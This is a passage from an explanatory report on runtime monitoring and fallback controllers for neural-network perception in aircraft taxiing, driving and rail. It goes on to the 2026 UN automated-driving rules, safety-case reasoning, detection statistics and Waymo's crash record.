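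Moving obstacles are harder to handle. The method in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) computes the areas that the car and another vehicle could reach, and switches to the backup controller if they overlap. The method assumes that the other vehicle will keep its speed and direction for a short time, so it could fail if that vehicle swerves suddenly. Computing time is also limited. According to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), simple checks that look one control period ahead need little computation but can become overcautious. Some other designs do more of the calculation during operation and revert to a stored safe manoeuvre if they run out of time.

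The backup must also remain usable throughout the trip. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) simulates a drone that must land if its vision fails, but must not land on a busy road. The software plans a safe landing at every step. The drone slows before the road until the software finds a plan that would take it safely across even without vision. A comparison version, which planned its landing only after its vision failed, landed on the road.

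The guarantee holds only if the backup and the switching logic work correctly, as *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes. The monitor also needs a correct estimate of x. If it takes the distance to an obstacle from the main perception software, and that software misses the obstacle, the monitor has no distance to check and never switches. This makes the taxiing experiments relevant to silent failures on roads and railways, where the main problem is usually that the system perceives its surroundings incorrectly.

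### Training a network only in the morning

Boeing's TaxiNet is a neural network that uses images from a camera on the aircraft's right wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the runway's centreline and the angle between its heading and that line. A conventional, handwritten controller uses these estimates to steer. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) gives Boeing's main requirement, that the aircraft stay within 1.5 m of the centreline. Boeing gave researchers at Berkeley an early version of TaxiNet without describing its training images, so they had to look for weaknesses without knowing which conditions the images had left out. They tested it in the flight simulator X-Plane, varying conditions such as the aircraft's starting position and the time of day.

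Collins Aerospace worked with Stanford University, the University of Minnesota and the Kestrel Institute to add run-time assurance to Boeing's taxiing platform. The American defence research agency DARPA supported the project, which the team described in *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Based Aircraft Taxiing* (2020). Three of its monitors estimated the aircraft's distance from the centreline without using the network, and a fourth examined the network's input:

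| Monitor | Method | Use |
|---|---|---|
| GPS | Adds up changes in position from the GPS velocity signal | Preferred estimate |
| Computer vision | Finds the centreline by conventional edge and pattern detection | If GPS is unavailable or less accurate |
| Inertial | Adds up measured accelerations from the last good estimate | If both of the others are unavailable |
| Network confidence | Checks whether the camera image resembles the training data | To let the aircraft recover from a temporary intervention |

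A selector chose the most reliable estimate, and a contingency manager then commanded normal speed, slow or halt. Slowing down shortened the stopping distance, gave the network time to improve its estimate, and avoided some unnecessary stops on the runway. The team generated the selector and the contingency manager from formal specifications, with a proof that each met its specification.

To create a fault, the team trained the network badly. They trained one version only on morning images and tested it taxiing at 4 p.m., and trained another only on afternoon images and tested it at noon. Cofer shows the monitors intervening to keep the aircraft safe in both cases. The demonstration is good evidence that the parts can work together. It provides little evidence of how often they would fail, because the presentation gives no failure rates with or without monitoring and the team knew in advance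 what kind of fault to expect.

The monitors were also less independent than they appear in the table. Small velocity errors accumulate, so the system reset the GPS position using the computer vision estimate. If the vision monitor followed the wrong painted line, the reset could carry that error into the GPS estimate. At NASA's Ames Research Center, He and Schumann combined a similar camera-based system with run-time monitoring to help meet European assurance objectives.

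### Measuring the effect of a monitor

In *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024) measured how much a monitor could help. They simulated a Cessna taxiing at 5 m/s under TaxiNet's control and calculated the starting positions and headings from which it would leave the runway. In the morning, the network misidentified a marking at the side of one runway as the centreline and steered the aircraft off. At night, the marking was too dark to cause this error, and the aircraft taxied safely from the same position.

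The researchers used these calculations to label camera images as safe or unsafe, then trained a second network to recognise the unsafe ones. This monitor learned from 240,000 images of three runways in the morning and at night. The tests took place in the evening and included two new runways.

Each time the monitor flagged an image, the backup controller reduced the aircraft's speed by 0.01 m/s. Of the starting states considered, the proportion that were unsafe fell from 25.75 per cent to 14.83 per cent. This was a reduction of 42 per cent, but more than half of the unsafe states remained unsafe.

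The backup was probably too gentle for some of them. At the 25 checks a second the system could manage, continuous alarms would slow the aircraft at only 0.25 m/s², so it would take 20 seconds and 50 m to stop. If it was pointing 30 degrees away from the centreline and did not turn, it would move 25 m sideways in that distance, and the edge of one runway was only 10 m from the centreline. The simplex rule requires switching while the backup can still succeed, but the monitor predicted whether the main controller would fail, so a correct alarm can come too late.

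The researchers could make the monitor more cautious by changing its alarm threshold. At San Francisco's airport in clear weather, one stricter threshold raised the share of unsafe images the monitor caught from 99.4 to 99.9 per cent, but its overall accuracy fell from 84.8 to 72.3 per cent because it flagged many more safe images.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

More recent work has tried to identify images that a network is likely to misread. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three methods of doing this and tests one monitor for each on a network that finds runways in images taken during landing.

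The first monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and attitude were within its operational design domain (ODD). The second looked for inputs unlike the training data, known as out-of-distribution data. It measured each image's brightness, colour saturation, amount of edge detail and entropy (roughly, how varied the image is), and rejected images with extreme values. The third compared the network's internal activity with patterns recorded when its output had been correct.

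The test used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that the network had not seen before. All three columns of percentages follow from the researchers' published rates by simple arithmetic:

| Monitors | Errors caught | Images rejected | Errors among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Operating conditions | 23% | 21% | 19.6% |
| Unfamiliar inputs | 20% | 19% | 19.9% |
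| Internal activity | 20% | 11% | 18.1% |
| All three | 48% | 41% | 17.7% |

Together, the monitors caught about half of the network's errors but also rejected correct answers on 31 per cent of all images. The last column shows that the unfamiliar-input monitor did hardly better than chance, since rejecting a fifth of the images at random would also catch about a fifth of the errors. The monitor of internal activity did about twice as well as chance.

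The ranking changed when the researchers corrupted the images. With heavy random noise, the network was wrong on 82 per cent of them. The unfamiliar-input monitor rejected every image, while the internal-activity monitor caught only about 6 per cent of the errors. Dario and colleagues conclude that such monitors still reject too many good answers for safety-critical use. Their network was small, their standard for a correct answer was strict, and they judged each image separately, whereas a real landing system could compare successive images. Other designs may well do better, but a network can still be right about an unfamiliar image and wrong about a familiar one.

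*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) reports a more promising result. Its monitor checks whether the network's internal representation contains the features it needs for its prediction. In a test on two contrasting sets of images, the monitor scored 0.96 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Given one random image from each set, it ranks the two correctly 96 per cent of the time. The usefulness of an alarm also depends on how common dangerous images are, which this score does not take into account.

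### Two hundred false alarms for nine real ones

Suppose a fleet drives 1,000,000 km and its perception software misses 10 hazards. A monitor catches 9 of them but also raises one false alarm every 5,000 km, or 200 in total. Only 9 of its 209 alarms, about 4 per cent, are therefore real. Waymo was driving two million miles a week in July 2025, and the same rate would produce about 640 false alarms a week over that distance.

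This is a good monitor by most standards, since it catches 90 per cent of the missed hazards and a single car would rarely raise a false alarm. Most of its alarms would still be false, because missed hazards are so rare. For at least half of them to be real, the monitor would have to raise no more than one false alarm every 111,000 km.

Engineers can move the threshold in either direction. The figures for the high and low settings below are also illustrative:

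| Threshold | Missed hazards caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 7 of 10 | 20 | 26% |
| Middle | 9 of 10 | 200 | 4% |
| Low | 10 of 10 | 1,000 | 1% |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle catches two more hazards but adds 180 false alarms, or 90 per hazard. Lowering it from middle to low catches one more hazard and adds 800 more false alarms. This second step is worthwhile only if missing a hazard does more than 800 times as much harm as responding to a false alarm.

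The right threshold therefore depends on what the alarm triggers. If the car only slows a little for a few seconds, 800 false alarms may be worth accepting to avoid a fatal crash. If it brakes to a halt on a freeway, some of those stops could cause crashes. A staged response, like the slow and halt commands in the taxiing demonstration, allows a low threshold for slowing and a higher one for stopping. Sending every alarm to a human supervisor would work less well, because someone who finds that 96 per cent are false will probably start to dismiss them.

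*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) also evaluates car monitors by whether they make a system safer without making it less available. A monitor that always raised the alarm would miss nothing, but it would prevent the car from driving at all.

Choosing a threshold with a guaranteed miss rate takes a lot of data on failures. With the method in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, engineers need at least 100 recorded perception faults to guarantee that a useful monitor will miss no more than 1 per cent of faults, and at least 1,000 to guarantee 0.1 per cent. The guarantee also weakens when a monitor matters most, which is when conditions in service differ from those in which engineers collected the data.

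### When the monitor has the same blind spot

The main objection is that a monitor with the same sensors or training data may miss the same hazards as the system it checks. Suppose that a car meets 1,000 hazards, and that the main system and the monitor each miss 10. If their errors are independent, there is only about a one in ten chance that they both miss the same hazard at least once. If they miss the same 10, the monitor catches none of the hazards that the main system misses. The monitor detects 99 per cent of all hazards in both cases, so developers need to test it on the ones that the main system misses.

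The taxiing research gives good reason to take this objection seriously. Chakraborty and colleagues trained five versions of TaxiNet from different random starting values and treated disagreement between them as an alarm. In some situations, all five confidently gave wrong answers. The researchers' own monitor did badly on a runway whose yellow lines confused TaxiNet, because none of the monitor's training runways had such lines.

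A second model of a different kind can catch some hazards that the first misses, even if both use the same camera. In a railway example from *RailVQA* (2026), an object detector that looked for standard targets such as people and cars reported no objects in a sequence of 20 images, although a bicycle was lying across the track. A more general model identified the bicycle in the same images. However, its instructions were to ignore the detector and look for anomalies, so the example does not show how often it would report a hazard on a clear track. A second model also would not help much if the camera's lens were dirty.

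A monitor is more independent if it uses a different sensor. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) checks a car's neural network with a simple geometric program that separates obstacles from the ground in lidar data. The program does not classify the obstacles, so it could not repeat the changes of label that contributed to the Tempe crash. If it finds an obstacle in the car's path that the network missed, the car brakes.

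The researchers tested the program on real data from Waymo's cars, in which 7,565 of the labelled obstacles posed a risk of collision. It automatically matched 7,402 of these. After inspecting the other 163 by hand, the researchers attributed 153 mismatches to inaccurate labels and 10 to a vehicle that the program had detected in two pieces. They concluded that it had missed none. The result is impressive, but the researchers were judging their own method, and the same vehicle could appear in many successive images, so there were fewer than 7,565 independent tests.

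They also ran 2,400 simulations, and in some they hid the obstacle from the car's main software. At speeds up to 17.71 m/s (40 mph), the monitored car did as well as one that braked from the start. The guarantee covers only stationary obstacles above a minimum height and assumes braking at 7.5 m/s². With ordinary firm braking of 4 m/s², the same formula gives a limit of about 13 m/s (29 mph). The program looks for things that stand above the ground, so it would not be much use against floodwater or a missing bridge.

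A monitor can also check whether the network's outputs are physically possible. Valentin and colleagues trained a network to locate the four corners of a runway in an image. Their monitor calculates the aircraft position and orientation that best fit those corners, then works out where the corners should appear from there. It raises an alarm if the mismatch is large relative to the network's uncertainty estimate. The four corners give eight coordinates, and the aircraft's position and orientation have six unknowns, which leaves two spare measurements for the check. GPS receivers use a similar method to find faulty satellite signals.

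In one image, the network placed the far end of the runway 184 m too close. No possible aircraft position fitted all four corners, so the monitor flagged the error. The researchers then introduced the same error into their other images, and the faulty cases were clearly distinguishable from the normal ones. But they acknowledge that the check cannot find perfectly correlated errors. If the network located a parallel runway of the same size, for example, its four corners would fit together and the monitor would accept a wrong position.

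Comparing the answer with a map and a GPS position could catch that mistake, because the aircraft would appear to be lined up with the wrong runway. A car could also compare the lane edges it detects with those on its map and slow down when they disagree. Roadworks would cause many disagreements, but slowing down is usually right there. The comparison depends on an accurate map, though. If the map still shows a bridge that has collapsed and the car's software also fails to detect the gap, the two will agree and the monitor will raise no alarm.

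## How regulators and safety cases judge awareness of hazards: the UN rules of 2026

Testing a detector or monitor well does not show that the whole vehicle is safe enough for public roads. On 24 June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body, adopted the first worldwide rules for judging this. They cover automated driving systems (ADS), with or without machine learning, but not partial automation such as BlueCruise. The rules set few numerical limits. Manufacturers must instead present an argument, backed by evidence, that their systems are safe, and the authorities judge both the argument and the evidence.

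### Who is bound, and from when

The forum voted on the same rules twice because two treaties cover overlapping groups of countries. More than half of the 62 parties to the older treaty took part and agreed unanimously, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. The United States, Canada and China belong only to the newer treaty, under which 13 countries voted in favour.

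| | UN Regulation No. 185 | Global Technical Regulation No. 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Document | ECE/TRANS/WP.29/2026/137 | ECE/TRANS/WP.29/2026/139 |
| Treaty | 1958 agreement | 1998 agreement |
| Who is bound | Every party that does not object or opt out | Nobody, until a country writes the rules into its own law |
| Approvals from other countries | Recognised | Not recognised |
| Start | Expected at the end of January 2027 | Established on 24 June 2026; each country sets its own date |

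The January date comes from a treaty notice that the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July. Regulation 185 takes effect after six months unless more than a fifth of the 62 parties (at least 13) object, which is unlikely after a unanimous vote. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) gives a wait of roughly one month, which cannot be right for this regulation.

According to NHTSA, countries that accepted the global technical regulation are expected to begin adopting some or all of it, and to explain in writing if they cannot. In *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley Austin thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into its own regulations, but that the rules may still influence what American regulators accept as good evidence.

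### What a manufacturer has to show

The draft that Sidley quotes requires the system to "detect and respond to objects and events relevant to" its driving, but sets no detection distance or acceptable rate of misses. The general standard is the safety of a competent and careful human driver. Draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs lets manufacturers choose how to define that driver, as long as they explain their method.

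Consumer Reports (2026), the American consumer organisation, told NHTSA that a hypothetical driver is a reasonable starting point but not enough without objective criteria. In its survey of American adults, 59 per cent strongly supported a "vision test" for automated vehicles. Such a test would work for pedestrians and cones but is harder to write for a flood, where the right response may be to leave the route several kilometres earlier. But with no numerical criterion, two manufacturers could defend very different recognition distances for the same hazard, and an authority would have little basis for rejecting the shorter one.

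Manufacturers must describe the operational design domain (ODD), including its roads, weather, lighting and traffic, and their tests must cover the domain's edges. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes a paragraph under which a safety case is robust only if testing gives "reasonable coverage of foreseeable operating conditions and events", including conditions beyond the domain. This is one of the more useful requirements, because a car may not detect that it has left its domain.

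The fallback rules are looser. According to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a system that relies on a person in the car must check that the person is ready and stop by itself if nobody responds. The rules specify when a vehicle must stop but not how or where, according to a guidance draft on GlobalAutoRegs. British officials listed open questions for a meeting in October 2026, including what a system must do after it has stopped because of a collision, the stage at which Cruise's car dragged a woman along the road. Another British paper, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, suggests possible requirements for when remote help fails to arrive, as happened in the San Francisco blackout.

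Some of the guidance on human roles is stricter. One proposal would make the system always responsible for detecting priority vehicles, and would delete examples in which remote staff do it (GlobalAutoRegs). A second would require the system to have some strategy for detecting and obeying instructions from police and road workers (GlobalAutoRegs). Both proposals date from the drafting of a larger guidance document. The UN working party on automated vehicles expected to receive a refined version in September 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

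The manufacturer also needs a safety management system, which sets out the procedures and responsibilities for controlling risk from design until the last vehicle leaves service. Internal and external auditors check it periodically. Even if an audit confirms that a company reviews each software release before sending it out, the reviewers may still overlook a specific case, such as school buses.

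Testing must combine simulation, test tracks and public roads, and assessors judge the combined coverage. Foretellix, which sells software for measuring coverage, concludes that miles driven no longer count as evidence. This conclusion goes further than the paragraphs it quotes, which call for a method, metrics and targets but still include real-world tests. A late amendment would require manufacturers to document the limits of every simulation tool (GlobalAutoRegs). British officials also found that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no matching provision for assessing them.

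Manufacturers must monitor vehicles in service and report critical and significant occurrences, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. Proposed guidance on GlobalAutoRegs would also require them to report repeated departures from the driving requirements, and remote intervention that differs from what the safety case describes. Passing stopped school buses week after week would probably qualify, even if nobody was hurt. The agent's wrong answer in Austin might also qualify, if the safety case assumed that agents could recognise a bus's signals.

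Vehicles must also record safety data. A May 2026 amendment proposed recording images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it (GlobalAutoRegs). If the impact in the Cruise crash had counted as the event, the recording would have shown the car moving off with the woman underneath, but would have ended almost two seconds before the car's final stop.

### A safety case for closed lanes

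To build a safety case, engineers divide a broad claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each directly. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) describes a way to automate part of this process, dividing goals by hazard, scenario or mode of operation. For a specific requirement, the evidence can be a full table of test results. A general requirement also needs an argument supported by figures and a description of how the system responds in relevant scenarios, according to *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025).

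Take the claim that a car recognises closed freeway lanes in time to stay out of them. An illustrative case might look like this:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| A. "In time" means at least 120 m at 65 mph on a dry road, and 225 m on a slippery one | Brake tests and the stopping-distance formula | Strong |
| B. The list of closure types includes every type the car will meet | Road authorities' manuals, driving logs, past incidents | Weakest |
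| C. The car recognises each listed type at that distance, by day and night and in rain | Track tests, simulation, replayed recordings | Fair, if the tests are varied |
| D. Data on planned closures is current when it reaches the car | Comparison of the feed with closures that crews actually set up | Depends on other organisations |
| E. A, B, C and D remain true after each software release | Repeated tests; closures entered per thousand encountered | Weak until the release has been in service |

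Sub-claim B is the weakest because testing the listed types of closure cannot reveal a type missing from the list. Suppose the car passes 3,000 tests of sub-claim C without a miss, enough for 95 per cent confidence that it misses fewer than one in a thousand. If an unlisted type makes up 2 per cent of real closures and the car misses half of those, it will enter one closure in a hundred, ten times the rate the tests seemed to rule out. A list might omit, for example, the kind of police traffic break that a Waymo car tried to overtake in November.

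The 3,000 tests also prove less about C than they appear to. Dividing them equally among ten types of closure gives 300 tests of each, which can show only that the car misses fewer than one in a hundred closures of that type.

An assessor should also object to the wording of the main claim, because a car could recognise every closure in time and still drive in if its planner gave priority to avoiding something else. Waymo named this kind of prioritisation as one of the causes of its May incidents. The case therefore needs a second branch about the car's response. Recognition and response are hard to separate in an end-to-end system, where a single neural network does everything from perception to decision. Japan has asked the UN group to consider whether such systems need separate requirements, because investigators may be unable to reproduce a failure or find its cause.

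A safety case can be complete on its own terms and still be wrong. On the Cambrian line, engineers had documents for each stage of development, but the same requirement was missing from all of them. The best protection is a reviewer who does not work for the manufacturer and whose job is to look for what the safety case has left out.

### What ISO 21448 and UL 4600 add

ISO 21448, "Safety of the intended functionality", is an international standard published in 2022. It covers hazards that arise when every component works as designed. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers faults such as a broken sensor or a crashed computer. On its own, ISO 26262 would have done little to address the danger in Tempe, where Uber's sensors and computers worked as designed and the danger came from the design's assumptions about how pedestrians behave.

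Engineers using ISO 21448 look for triggering conditions, the circumstances that expose a weakness in the design. For closed lanes, one might be low sun behind widely spaced cones. Engineers sort scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. They address known hazardous scenarios by changing the design or restricting where the vehicle drives. They can only search for unknown hazardous scenarios, through varied testing and close monitoring of what happens on the road. Sub-claim B involves the same difficulty, and the standard requires the search but cannot specify when it is complete.

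UL 4600 is an American standard for the safety cases of autonomous products, first published in 2020. Koopman, who criticised Cruise and Waymo in the cases above, led the drafting. The standard lists topics that a safety case has to address, including lessons from earlier failures, and calls for an independent assessment, but it sets no pass mark for driving. It also calls for safety performance indicators, which are measurements tied to particular claims that show when a claim is no longer true. For sub-claim E, the indicator would be the number of closures entered per thousand encountered.

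The European Commission tested several safety indicators on recorded human driving that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, GlobalAutoRegs reports. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving fairly well, scoring 0.883 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance. But a car alone in a closed lane has empty road ahead, so this indicator would probably rate it as very safe until it reached the crew.

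### Thirty million miles without an event

If a dangerous event happens at random r times per mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is e^(−rn). To be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below r, a company needs that chance to be no more than 5 per cent, so

n ≥ ln(20)/r ≈ 3/r

Showing a rate below one event per 10 million miles takes 30 million miles without an event. A single event raises the requirement to about 47 million. Waymo was driving two million miles a week in July 2025, and at that pace 30 million miles would take 15 weeks. The US has slightly more than one road death per 100 million miles driven. Showing a rate below one death per 100 million miles would take 300 million miles without a death, or nearly three years at Waymo's pace.

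The software rarely stays the same for so long. Waymo's faulty release of August 2025 was in wide use for about seven weeks before the company began replacing it, long enough for about 14 million miles. Strictly, the count starts again with each release. A manufacturer can argue that old evidence still applies because a change affected only one part of the system. Often that will be true, but Waymo's August change also affected how an older feature behaved. Tests in simulation have an advantage because engineers can rerun all of them on the new version before anyone rides in it.

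Mileage also gives little information about rare hazards. If a car meets one closed freeway lane every 10,000 miles, 30 million miles include only 3,000 closures, which is no more than the tests of sub-claim C include.

### Waymo's crash record and its repeated failures

Waymo's overall crash figures are much better than its record with school buses and roadworks would suggest. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), written by Waymo employees, found that the company's driverless cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or death than human drivers over the same distance. Because serious crashes are rare, the 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, from 39 to 99 per cent, but even the lower end is a large improvement. Waymo's later figures, covering more than 100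 million miles, show a similar reduction.

The researchers based the human crash rate on police-reported crashes in the same areas. They left out freeways and adjusted for the parts of each city where Waymo's cars drive most, since a busy centre has more crashes per mile than a suburb. They counted crashes regardless of who was at fault.

Critics dispute what the comparison means more than the arithmetic. Waymo's staff chose the method. The human average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or driving old cars with poor brakes, so a system could beat it and still fall short of the competent and careful driver in the UN rules. Waymo's cars have also driven too few miles to settle how they compare with human drivers on deaths. A study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re partly answers the objection about old cars. In it, Di Lillo and colleagues (2024) found 92 per cent fewer bodily injury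 claims over 25.3 million miles than for human drivers in general, and 90 per cent fewer than for drivers of recent models.

Both findings can be true because an average is dominated by common crashes. Suppose that a particular hazard causes one in a thousand of the serious crashes that human drivers have. A robotaxi is ten times as likely as a human to crash there and 85 per cent less likely everywhere else. Its overall rate, as a share of the human rate, is

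0.999 × 0.15 + 0.001 × 10 ≈ 0.16

The headline reduction falls only from 85 to 84 per cent, so someone looking only at the total would not notice the problem. The actual effect is even smaller, because Waymo reported no collisions in the school bus violations or the freeway closures. The 56.7 million miles also ended in January 2025, before the August release and before Waymo offered freeway rides.

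The crash record is a good reason to think that replacing human drivers with Waymo's cars on ordinary city streets prevents injuries. It doesn't justify accepting the cars' repeated illegal passes of school buses, because a regulator can require Waymo to correct these without losing that benefit. Consumer Reports asks for the figures that would allow a fairer judgement, including miles travelled, whether the car had left its operational design domain (ODD), and whether remote staff were involved.

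### Approval before service or correction afterwards

In the European Union, an authority has to approve a type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) introduced specific rules for fully automated vehicles. China published a mandatory standard in July 2026, which applies to new types from July 2027 and to all types a year later (GlobalAutoRegs). In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA acts on defects afterwards, usually through a recall. States can also require permits, which California used to restrict Waymo's freeway driving.

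Regulators who wait for defects to appear can use evidence from real roads, and this approach let Waymo's cars start reducing injuries years before any authority could have agreed on a complete test. But it exposes the public to failures before regulators know about them. NHTSA, for example, learned of the school bus problem from a news report. Under the UN rules, an authority could ask before approval how the car behaves near a stopped school bus and refuse approval if the answer was poor.

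Approval might not have helped in this case, because the behaviour arrived in an update to cars already in service. The value of approval depends on how later changes are controlled, which is still under discussion. In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed that manufacturers manage their AI through audited company processes, so that updated models would not each need new approval. Approving every update separately would probably be unworkable, and would delay urgent repairs. But under the Dutch proposal, the company itself would judge whether a change like Waymo's August release mattered, which is roughly the American position.

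Prior approval can also give false assurance. Before the Cambrian signalling entered service, an independent assessor accepted documents that did not address the fault. The two approaches work better together, and the UN rules combine an initial assessment with reporting in service. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the motoring federation FIA welcomed the rules as the start of a framework and warned against treating them as final proof of the technology. The UN group plans further amendments, with drafts due in January 2028 and January 2029 (GlobalAutoRegs).

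American policy is moving more slowly towards the same kind of evidence. NHTSA is collecting comments until July 2027 for new voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases, work zones and remote assistance. The agency also wants to extend its crash-reporting programme by three years, with lighter requirements (NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026)). Consumer Reports warns that a safety case could become a paperwork exercise if nobody outside the company evaluates it.

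Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, which became law in May 2024, a company must first obtain authorisation for a self-driving vehicle and then remains responsible for how it drives. The government must publish safety principles that aim for at least the standard of careful and competent human drivers. The Act also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to find causes rather than assign blame, a role closer to RAIB's than to NHTSA's.

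Most of this depends on detailed regulations. In June 2025 the government planned to start small commercial pilots in spring 2026 and the full system in the second half of 2027. The engineering company HORIBA MIRA (2023) had advised against a fixed list of tests for low-speed automated vehicles, because the technology was changing too quickly and no standard method of assurance existed. It recommended that manufacturers submit a safety case report to the regulator, with evidence on the vehicle's operation, safety analysis and testing, and on the company's management of safety.
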